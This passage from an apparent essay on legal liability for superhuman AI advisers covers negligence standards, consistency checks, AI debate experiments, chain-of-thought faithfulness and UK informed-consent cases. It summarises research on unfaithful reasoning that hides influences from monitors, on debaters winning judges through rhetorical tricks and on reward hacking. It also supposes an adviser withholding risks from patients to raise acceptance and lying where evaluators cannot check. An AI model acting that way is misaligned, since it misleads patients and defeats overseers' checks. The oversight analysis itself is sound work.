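The people who build a superhuman adviser have peers, though the adviser itself may not. Choi would have courts examine the developers' work instead of treating the system as a black box. He asks whether AI developers should be held to the custom-based malpractice standard that American law has traditionally applied to doctors and lawyers.

Choi argues that an occupation qualifies for this treatment when its science is uncertain enough to require judgment, when even competent work sometimes ends badly, and when society cannot do without the service. AI developers partly meet the first condition. They choose learning methods and settings largely by trial and error, but mostly from options that have worked before, and Choi expects experts to agree on more of these choices in time. They meet the second condition because a model only approximates the world, which makes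 bad results unavoidable. In 2024 Choi did not think society yet depended on AI, so he favoured strict liability for the time being.

He compares this with the treatment of early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute's first *Restatement of Torts* classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not fully control their aircraft, crashes caused serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. As AI becomes essential, Choi would move to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on what developers should do, and to the customary standard where they disagree.

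Under either standard, the owner of the best system in the world could lose a lawsuit. Other engineers could testify that a competent team would have rerun old cases before releasing an update, even if they could not tell whether the system's medical advice was sound. But if no developer reran old cases, the customary standard would excuse them all, as it would have excused the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. Choi notes that only a handful of organisations have had enough computing power to build the most advanced systems, so the available experts may work for the defendant or its few competitors. And if AI systems come to do most of the engineering, there may be no human peers to judge that work either.

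### Judging a single false statement

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) applies the comparison to individual statements. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Regulators or industry bodies might adopt this standard, and its use would not be limited to lawsuits. It applies whether or not anybody was harmed, because tracing harm is expensive and would miss people who never discover that a system misled them.

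An evaluator first decides whether the statement was likely to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. The evaluator then decides whether the system should have recognised this, given the information it could have had when it made the statement and the abilities of AI systems at that time. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one part of it. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems, asked about the same hats, would have given a more truthful answer, and "I don't know" counts as one.

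They deliberately ignore the ability of the particular system that made the statement. If they took it into account, a company could excuse its falsehoods by releasing a system that was weak or seemed weak.

Sometimes no comparable system exists, or all comparable systems share an incentive to make the same false claim. The evaluators could then train their own benchmark systems to score the accuracy of statements from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. If the evaluators score a statement at 0.1 and the benchmark scores it at 0.2, the statement is negligent. If the benchmark instead scores it at 0.6, the statement is excused, because a system of ordinary ability could not have been expected to recognise that it was false.

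A system can fail this test despite a good average. If A recommends penicillin to the allergic patient as safe, any benchmark that reads her notes will find the mistake, however few mistakes A makes overall. But a superhuman adviser could make a false statement that it could easily recognise as false and the benchmark could not. The standard would excuse the statement because it disregards the adviser's greater ability, and the evaluators would probably not even notice the falsehood. Evans and colleagues recognise that evaluators who understand less than the system must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of its knowledge, or accept those claims and let it lie freely.

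### Who would set the baseline

Recent writers disagree about whether legislatures should write special rules for AI. Diamantis expects that individual American states would be the most likely to enact his rule, because they already collect much of the accident data. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes laws written for particular technologies. He argues that legislators know too little about where a technology is going, and that large companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. Under Diamantis's rule, such companies would lobby hard over who counts as doing "the same type of conduct". If generalists make 50 errors per 1,000 cases and specialists make 15, B passes when compared with generalists but fails when compared with specialists. Lawyers in the Intel pension case argued over a similar choice of benchmark.

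In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Dickinson. He thinks the most advanced AI urgently needs regulation in which government bodies or neutral experts investigate and reduce risks in advance. Until that regulation exists, he thinks tort law, including negligence, largely has to govern such AI. Abraham and Sharkey expect negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes each to suit different uses of AI.

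That seems sensible for advisers too. A regulator could compile reliable injury rates for a system that reads scans, and a court could consider them alongside a comparison of versions. If a system designs a unique treatment for each patient, the court would learn more from how its developers tested it.

### What has to be counted

A court can compare injury rates only if someone finds the injuries. For missed tumours, that means following patients over time. A contribution to JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication at Harvard, proposes a legal duty to monitor AI systems after release and report their failures. Without such a duty, a company that investigated its errors carefully would look more dangerous than one that did not.

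An injury rate depends on the number of cases as much as the number of injuries. Evans and colleagues warn that dividing a system's falsehoods by its total claims would reward making many obviously true claims. B's owner could similarly lower B's rate by adding patients with trivial complaints. If B took on another 50,000 such patients and made no errors with them, its rate would fall from 20 to 13.3 per 1,000. The combined rate would fall only to 14.3, so B would pass despite having injured as many people as before.

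Honest companies face the reverse problem, because hospitals may send a better system the harder cases. Suppose a system makes 10 errors per 1,000 routine cases and 100 per 1,000 difficult ones, while doctors make 20 and 200. If 90% of the system's cases are difficult, compared with 10% of the doctors', the system's overall rate is 91 errors per 1,000 cases and the doctors' is 38. The system would fail the test even though it makes half as many errors per case as the doctors on both types of case.

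Evaluators could sort cases by difficulty before comparing them, using facts that doctors recorded before anyone gave advice, such as the patient's age and the size of the tumour. But a superhuman adviser may detect difficulties that those facts do not reveal. Assigning patients at random to the system or to doctors would avoid this problem, but few patients would agree to risk being assigned to a doctor once it was clear that the system was much better. Evaluators could still assign patients at random between two versions of the system, as long as neither was known to be worse.

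None of this helps when later events don't show whether the advice was wrong, as with advice to settle a lawsuit. Choi quotes the law professor Andrew Selbst, who writes that when an AI system is built to predict something nobody can observe, "there may be no way to know how far off the approximation is".

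## Consistency checks and debate: testing answers that no expert can mark

Even when no later event can show whether an adviser was right, its answers may contradict each other. Suppose a client is deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. An AI system tells her she has a 60 per cent chance of winning at trial, but when she asks about her chance of losing, it answers 50 per cent. She needs no legal training to see that at least one answer is wrong.

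A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers developed both methods to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and neither needs an expert who could have given the advice.

### What a contradiction proves

An adviser that puts the client's chance of winning at 60 per cent should be willing to pay up to 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if she wins. If it also puts her chance of losing at 50 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if she loses. It would therefore pay £1.10 for both tickets. Only one can pay out, so the adviser would get back £1 and lose 10p whether she won or lost.

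The certain loss proves that the adviser has made a mistake but does not show which answer is wrong. If her true chance of winning is 60 per cent, the second answer is wrong, and if it is 50 per cent, the first is wrong. If it is 20 per cent, both are badly wrong.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. She then looks for cases where the system's answers break that relation.

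Fluri and colleagues began with chess because chess programs already beat every human. No expert can reliably mark such a program's rating of a position, but a beginner knows that rotating the board by 90 degrees changes nothing if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), by rotating and reflecting 200,000 random positions of this kind. Leela's ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions.

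In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move. Once Black had made that move, the estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Having the program search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

They tested two OpenAI language models on 380 forecasting questions, whose outcomes were not yet known. They counted an inconsistency as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

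| What consistency requires | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong failures | GPT-4: strong failures |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A total that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance that two events both happen is the same whichever event the calculation starts from | 68.6% | 58.8% |

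Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong failures on the rewording test. The researchers checked this by repeating identical questions, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

The legal tests used real case records. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made some of their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

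### Why passing proves little

Fluri and colleagues warn that a system that passes consistency checks may still be unreliable. A simple example is a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question. Its probabilities that an event will and won't happen always add up to 100 per cent, and rewording a question never changes its answer.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks. The constant forecaster, which answers 50 per cent to every question, would pass seven of them. It would fail the other three, two of which involve conditional probabilities. For example, if it gives event A a 50 per cent chance, and event B a 50 per cent chance if A happens, it should give a 25 per cent chance that both happen, but it answers 50 per cent.

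Passing all ten would not prove accuracy either. A medical adviser that had learned from a forged drug trial could give consistent but wrong answers about the drug.

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecaster. They counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if it was as inconsistent as the client's 60 and 50 per cent. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the tests that paired an event with its opposite. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

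Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by comparing each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Inconsistency on one check of conditional probabilities correlated strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check that pairs an event with its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the less consistent models tended to be more accurate. The researchers tested only a few models, and more capable models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

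A developer could also train a system to pass consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them consistent, the model improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong failures on the check that uses such pairs fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. An evaluator should therefore choose checks that the developer has not trained the system to pass.

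### How a debate works

Unlike a consistency check, which uses only the system's own answers, a debate gives a second system a reason to find errors in them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems receive the same question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

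In their example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The human judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that her passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every relevant consideration herself, but she can assess each one when a debater raises it.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, not as a general truth.

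The claim is most convincing when a debater can break a large question into small ones. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same method would work for medical records. Suppose a system claims that a million records contain 5,000 allergic reactions to a drug, and its opponent knows this is false. The system must give a separate count for each half of the records. If the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong, and the opponent names it. The system then divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single record, which the judge can read.

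Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation. The judge can solve some problems alone (the class computer scientists call P) and check proposed solutions to harder ones (NP). By judging a debate between perfect players, the judge could settle every problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. They present this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and AI systems are not perfect players.

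The original theory also required the honest debater to do an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount, even against a dishonest side that does far more.

Advice to settle a lawsuit is harder to divide into separate parts than a count of records. Whether the advice is sound may depend on how 50 considerations combine, and the debate's judge may be unable to assess the combination even if she understands each one.

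### Experiments with less informed judges

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it already, so experimenters need a baseline. Some record how well judges do without help. Many also use "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

Early results depended on what the debaters could see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human debaters who had read a passage hidden from the judge helped more than a single adviser did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the passage. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks once judges can read the passage too. The judges may have benefited mainly from the debaters' quotations.

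In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to argue for. This baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who always accepts such a consultant's answer is right only half the time. If a real adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, so is a client who always accepts its answers. Debate helps the client only if it exposes enough of the wrong answers without leading her to reject too many correct ones.

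More recent experiments with people have given encouraging but modest results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Consultancy tended to raise their confidence even when they were wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between a true and a false statement. In the main experiment, they chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

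The rise was statistically significant, but people who ignored the debate and guessed again would have reached about 50 per cent. Judging from the published percentages, about 92 people read these debates, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than chance. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones.

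When AI models acted as judges in the same study, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of seven AI judges discuss their answers, which is relevant to whether a court could use a panel of AI systems as a responsible body of opinion. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different models may not explain the whole improvement.

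Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler procedure on programming problems and logic puzzles, where they could check every answer. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening objection, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

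An independent critic may also make training safer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploited an AI judge's weaknesses less than models trained without an opponent did.

### When the better speaker wins

Debate can fail if judges reward presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to influence how everything after it was interpreted. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

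Among 369 participants, these techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own, because few participants saw each one.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such techniques may be smaller than the study found. But nobody had trained these debaters to persuade human judges, and a system that had practised on thousands of people might find more effective techniques.

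Earlier work on sequential debates, in which one side answers the other, found that judges favoured the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had both sides speak at once. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they appear to believe. This would help judges find the truth if the models' beliefs were accurate, but the experiment could not test that because its questions were subjective.

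### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A court that examines unfaithful reasoning for a logical basis, as *Bolitho* requires, may be examining a justification that had no effect on the advice.

One common test adds a hint to the question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several studies in which models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers remove the reasoning, insert a mistake into it or replace it with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

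Stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without it. This is good news for difficult advice, where the model may rely heavily on the written steps to reach its answer. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. And *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that reasoning can appear faithful while leaving out an important factor, which makes the model hard to monitor.

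*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that a lawyer could follow. The tester changes the factors that the model called decisive and sees whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose a model advises a client to settle because her main witness is unreliable. The tester replaces the witness with an excellent one and asks again. If the model still recommends settling, the witness was probably not decisive. But the model may have had a second good reason to settle, so the test works best when the tester varies several facts.

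A system's stated reasons can be good even if they are unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe how it reached its answer. If a system advises that a claim is out of time, a lawyer can check the dates and the statute without knowing how the system reached that conclusion. Faithfulness matters when the court cannot check the argument and has to rely on the system's account of what it considered, which will often be the case with a superhuman adviser's most valuable advice.

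### What each method could prove in court

A consistency check can prove that the system made an error, but the claimant must also show that the error affected her. Suppose the system put her chance of winning at trial at 60 per cent in one answer and 50 per cent in another. If winning would bring her £200,000, losing would bring nothing, and legal costs are negligible, a trial is worth £120,000 on average under the first answer and £100,000 under the second. If the other side offered £110,000, the first answer suggests refusing and the second suggests accepting, so the contradiction could have changed her decision. If the offer was £80,000, both answers suggest refusing it.

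An error doesn't prove carelessness either. Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player. The claimant has a better case if the company could easily have found the contradiction. Suppose it costs 10p to ask each question again in its opposite form, and in one case in 1,000 this would prevent an average loss of £10,000. The company would spend 10p per question to prevent an expected loss of £10. A judge could find that the company was careless to omit the check, even without knowing which answer was right.

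A court would have to control how the parties searched for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures when they searched deliberately for positions on which Leela would fail as when they tested positions at random. A claimant who tried 10,000 rewordings would probably find a contradiction in any system. A failure rate on questions the court had fixed in advance would be fairer evidence, especially if the court could compare it with an earlier version's rate.

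A debate verdict is much weaker evidence. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, and debate judges are right 57.6 per cent of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. They would reject about 29 of the 50 wrong answers, but also about 403 of the 950 correct ones. Only 6.7 per cent of the rejected advice would be wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all advice. For rejected advice to be more likely wrong than right, the judges would need to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Disputed advice is probably wrong more often than advice in general, which would make a rejection stronger evidence of error, but nobody knows how much more often.

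The objections raised in a debate may be more useful to a court than the debate's verdict. Suppose an opposing system's objection is that the patient's notes record kidney disease and that damaged kidneys cannot clear the recommended drug. The court can read the notes and ask a pharmacist about the drug. If both points are correct, the court has found an error, regardless of which system argued better. If nobody can check the objection, it justifies only further inquiry, such as ordering the company to disclose its test results.

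Tests of stated reasoning can reveal an influence that the adviser did not disclose. Suppose the client's file contained a note that her law firm wanted to close cases before the end of the year. An engineer could run the system 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the system recommended settling 80 times with the note and 40 times without, and its reasons never mentioned the note, the court would have strong evidence that the firm's interests had affected the advice. The client could fairly complain that the advice did not serve her interests alone, even though the test would not show that settling was a mistake. The engineer would need the version of the system that gave the advice and the file as it stood that day, so a company that deleted old versions could make the test impossible.

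## Montgomery and McCulloch: what a client must be told before consenting

A doctor can choose the right operation, perform it well and still be negligent because she did not tell the patient about its risks. British courts still use the Bolam test to decide whether she chose and performed the operation carefully. Since 2015, however, they have decided what she should have disclosed mainly by asking what would have mattered to the patient. They can answer that without hearing from other doctors, so this part of the law looks promising for judging an adviser that has no human peers.

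### A high-risk birth in Lanarkshire

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. The main danger is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to follow the head through the mother's pelvis. The parties in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) agreed that diabetic mothers faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk of it.

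In about 70 per cent of cases, staff can free the baby by pushing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. But 11 per cent of the mothers bleed heavily after the birth, and 3.8 per cent suffer the most severe kind of tear. The baby's risk of nerve damage to an arm was about 1 in 500, and its risk of brain damage or death was below 1 in 1,000. A planned caesarean would have avoided nearly all of these risks.

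Montgomery's obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, knew about the risk and did not mention it. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely. She also believed that if she raised the subject "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in mothers' interests. During the delivery the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

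### From Sidaway to material risk

The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because they followed *Sidaway* (1985), in which a majority of the House of Lords applied the Bolam test to warnings as well as treatment. Two experts supported McLellan's silence, so a responsible body of opinion accepted it.

*Sidaway* allowed two exceptions. Lord Bridge thought a judge could insist on a warning that was obviously necessary for an informed choice, such as one about a 10 per cent risk of a stroke. A doctor also had to answer direct questions truthfully. The Scottish judges held that neither exception helped Montgomery. They considered the tiny risk of grave injury instead of the 9 to 10 per cent risk of an emergency, and they did not count her expression of worry as a question.

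The Supreme Court abandoned *Sidaway*. A doctor must now take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows the material risks of the recommended treatment and knows of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which a patient who was blind in one eye faced a risk of losing the sight of the other. A doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not because the doctor expects the patient to make a bad choice.

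Lord Kerr and Lord Reed reasoned that medical experts are needed to say what risks an operation carries, but not to decide which of them a patient should hear about. Applying the Bolam test to disclosure would protect differences in how much respect doctors show their patients rather than differences in medical opinion. Lady Hale thought McLellan's objection to caesareans was not purely medical, because it seemed to reflect a belief that vaginal delivery was morally preferable.

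The judgment leaves unclear whether the 1-in-500 risk of nerve damage applies to all vaginal births by diabetic mothers or only to those in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. The risk is about ten times as high on the first reading. The result did not depend on this, because a reasonable mother would want to know about a one-in-ten chance of the shoulders getting stuck, which is an emergency, even if her baby was almost certain to survive it unharmed. The court said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life and what alternatives she has.

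Montgomery also had to prove that a warning would have changed her decision. McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean, and the court accepted this.

### Why somebody must still know the risk

In *Montgomery*, the Supreme Court could judge without expert help what a pregnant woman would care about, but it needed obstetricians to say how often babies' shoulders get stuck during birth. The Court of Appeal separated these two steps in *Duce* (2018), which the Supreme Court later applied in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Experts must first establish which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, and the court then decides for itself which of those were material. Mrs Duce, who had suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy in 2008, lost because gynaecologists at that time did not know enough about the risk for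 the law to require a warning.

For a superhuman adviser, the first step may be very easy or nearly impossible. If the company's logs record that the system estimated a 9 per cent risk of an emergency and never mentioned it to the patient, a judge can find the omission without expert help. If the system never estimated the risk, the patient must show that it should have. Hospital records could prove this for a harm that had affected 90 of the last 1,000 patients, but not for a risk that arose from one patient's unusual combination of conditions.

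An AI system might withhold information for a reason like McLellan's. If developers train it to get as many patients as possible to accept the treatment with the best results, it might learn to leave out facts that lead patients to refuse. The system might also be right about the medicine far more often than McLellan was, but under *Montgomery* that would be no defence for withholding them.

An engineer could test for this by submitting the same file twice, once with a question from the patient and once with one from a consultant. The two answers should differ in vocabulary, but if only the consultant's answer included the 9 per cent risk, the court would have good evidence that the system was withholding it from patients.

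### Ten treatments, four of them reasonable

Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains, and the cardiologist Dr Labinjoh saw him both times. She did not prescribe or discuss anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after his second discharge. His family argued that the drugs were a reasonable alternative that Labinjoh should have discussed. They wanted the court to decide which alternatives were reasonable, as it decides which risks are material.

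In McCulloch, the UK Supreme Court applied the Bolam test to the question of which treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient. It gave the example of a patient with ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of doctors. The patient's own doctor thinks that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body agrees with her. She must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four, even if she prefers one. If having no treatment is reasonable, she must include that as an option. She does not have to mention the other six, even if she knows that responsible colleagues would offer them.

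Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows reasoned that deciding which treatments suit a patient takes medical skill, just as identifying the risks of an operation does. They thought a wider duty would make doctors present treatments they considered unsuitable. Patients would receive long lists that made the choice harder, and doctors could not predict which other treatments a court might later decide they should have listed.

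*Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the case, objects that the decision is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of its progress. Suppose a second doctor properly considers seven of the ten treatments reasonable. Her patients hear about seven options, while the first doctor's patients hear about four. The court can reply that these doctors differ in their medical opinions, whereas *Montgomery* was concerned with doctors' attitudes to patients. But a patient who would have chosen the fifth treatment is equally uninformed whether the doctor's medical opinion or attitude to patients kept it from being mentioned.

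I think the court was right not to make doctors describe every fringe remedy. Its rule is harder to defend when the doctor knows that responsible colleagues offer a particular treatment, because she could say so in one sentence, explain why she disagrees, and let the patient seek a second opinion.

### An eleventh option

Suppose an AI system proposes an eleventh treatment for the same patient. It estimates that she would have a 75 per cent chance of survival, compared with 60 per cent under the best of the four. No doctor recognises the eleventh as a sensible treatment.

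A doctor who shares that view need not mention it, because it has even less professional support than the six treatments she may leave out. The law is less clear if she privately believes the system, because the doctor in the court's example has decided against the other options.

If the system advises patients directly, the company's duty depends on which treatment it recommends. An adviser that recommends the eleventh treatment must disclose its material risks and describe the four conventional alternatives. An adviser that recommends one of the four can probably leave out the eleventh, because responsible doctors would not call the eleventh reasonable. The Bolam test already gives companies an incentive to suppress unusual advice, and this difference adds to it, because a patient who never hears of the eleventh treatment is unlikely to sue over it.

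The test McCulloch's family proposed would give a better answer here. Any reasonable patient would attach significance to a possible gain of 15 percentage points in her chance of survival, if there was some reason to believe the estimate.

The information would be of limited use to her. As Lady Hale noted in *Montgomery*, a patient cannot make a doctor provide treatment that the doctor considers futile or inappropriate. A second doctor would probably agree with the first. But she could ask what evidence supports the estimate, look for a clinical trial, or find a surgeon willing to seek a court's approval, as the Simms family did. She might also prefer one of the four treatments because it would leave the eleventh possible later. This could matter a great deal if one option was a drug and another was removing the organ.

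### A risk that no doctor can verify

Suppose the system estimates that a routine operation has a 3 per cent risk of causing permanent memory loss in a particular patient. Doctors know the general rate is 0.1 per cent and cannot see why this patient would be different. Under *Duce*, a doctor does not have to warn of a risk she could not reasonably have known about, but this doctor has read the estimate, even though she cannot check it.

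The warning matters even if she doubts the system. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is right, and that otherwise the general rate applies, her estimate should be about 0.4 per cent, four times the general rate. If she thinks the system is as likely to be right as wrong, her estimate should be about 1.6 per cent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), Lord Bingham said a surgeon had a duty to warn of a 1 to 2 per cent risk of a seriously adverse result.

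She could tell the patient that the system has given this warning and that she cannot confirm it. The patient could then postpone the operation, ask for further tests or go ahead.

Doctors could not pass on every such warning. A system might produce 300 for one patient, and the court in *Montgomery* said that "bombarding" a patient with technical information does not fulfil the duty. Someone who knows both medicine and the patient has to select the risks that matter to her, since a violinist, for example, may care more about a numb fingertip than about a scar.

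Critics of the *Montgomery* rule said that doctors lack the time to find out what a patient cares about and check that she has understood. An AI system may be well suited to this work because it can spend an hour on it. A judge who could not assess the system's medical advice could still read the transcript and decide whether the system left out something that plainly mattered to the patient.

### The same division in investment advice

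Les and Janet O'Hare had built up an engineering business and were worth between about £25 million and £38 million. They made five investments between 2007 and 2010 on the advice of their private bank, Coutts. They later sued the bank for just under £3.3 million, arguing that a persuasive banker had led them to take much more risk than they would otherwise have accepted.

In the High Court's *O'Hare & Ors v Coutts & Co* (2016), Mr Justice Kerr used the Bolam test to decide whether the investments were suitable, but not how much the bank should have explained. He drew on *Montgomery*, and on a Northern Irish decision that a solicitor must also have a proper dialogue with the client. The expert witnesses showed him that the industry had little agreement about how advisers should handle a client's appetite for risk, and he did not think that what a client was told should depend on the individual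 adviser's attitude. The financial regulator's rules already required a similar explanation and did not refer to a responsible body of opinion.

The O'Hares still lost their claim over these investments, because Kerr found that the bank had explained them fully and that Mr O'Hare had made the first with his "eyes wide open". Gatehouse Chambers' *Mr Les O'Hare & Mrs Janet O'Hare v Coutts & Co* (2017) therefore describes Kerr's remarks about the tests as obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on them and later courts need not follow them.

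If later courts follow them, clients of a superhuman investment adviser would benefit. Suppose the adviser puts a retired couple's savings into a fund that has a 1-in-20 chance of losing half its value within a year. A judge might be unable to tell whether the fund suited the couple, but could easily decide that the adviser should have told them about that chance. Kerr also accepted that a banker may persuade a client to take more risk, provided the client can afford it and the risk is not foolhardy, so a full explanation does not guarantee that the client agreed freely.

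### Whether patients must know that AI was used

A patient might also want to know that a machine helped to choose her treatment. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that American doctors would not generally be liable for failing to tell her. He thought courts might require disclosure if the patient asked, if the system was especially opaque or played an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to cut costs rather than improve care, but he was not certain they would even then. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still found the law uncertain and proposed a solution based on shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

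Cohen also asked whether a doctor who overrules an AI system must tell the patient. Dr Lee, the radiologist, did this when she dismissed a shadow that a system had marked. Most patients would want to know about a 3.7 per cent chance of a tumour, and many would ask for the follow-up scan. But if responsible radiologists would also have dismissed the shadow, Lee could argue under *McCulloch* that the scan was not a reasonable option and that she did not have to mention it.

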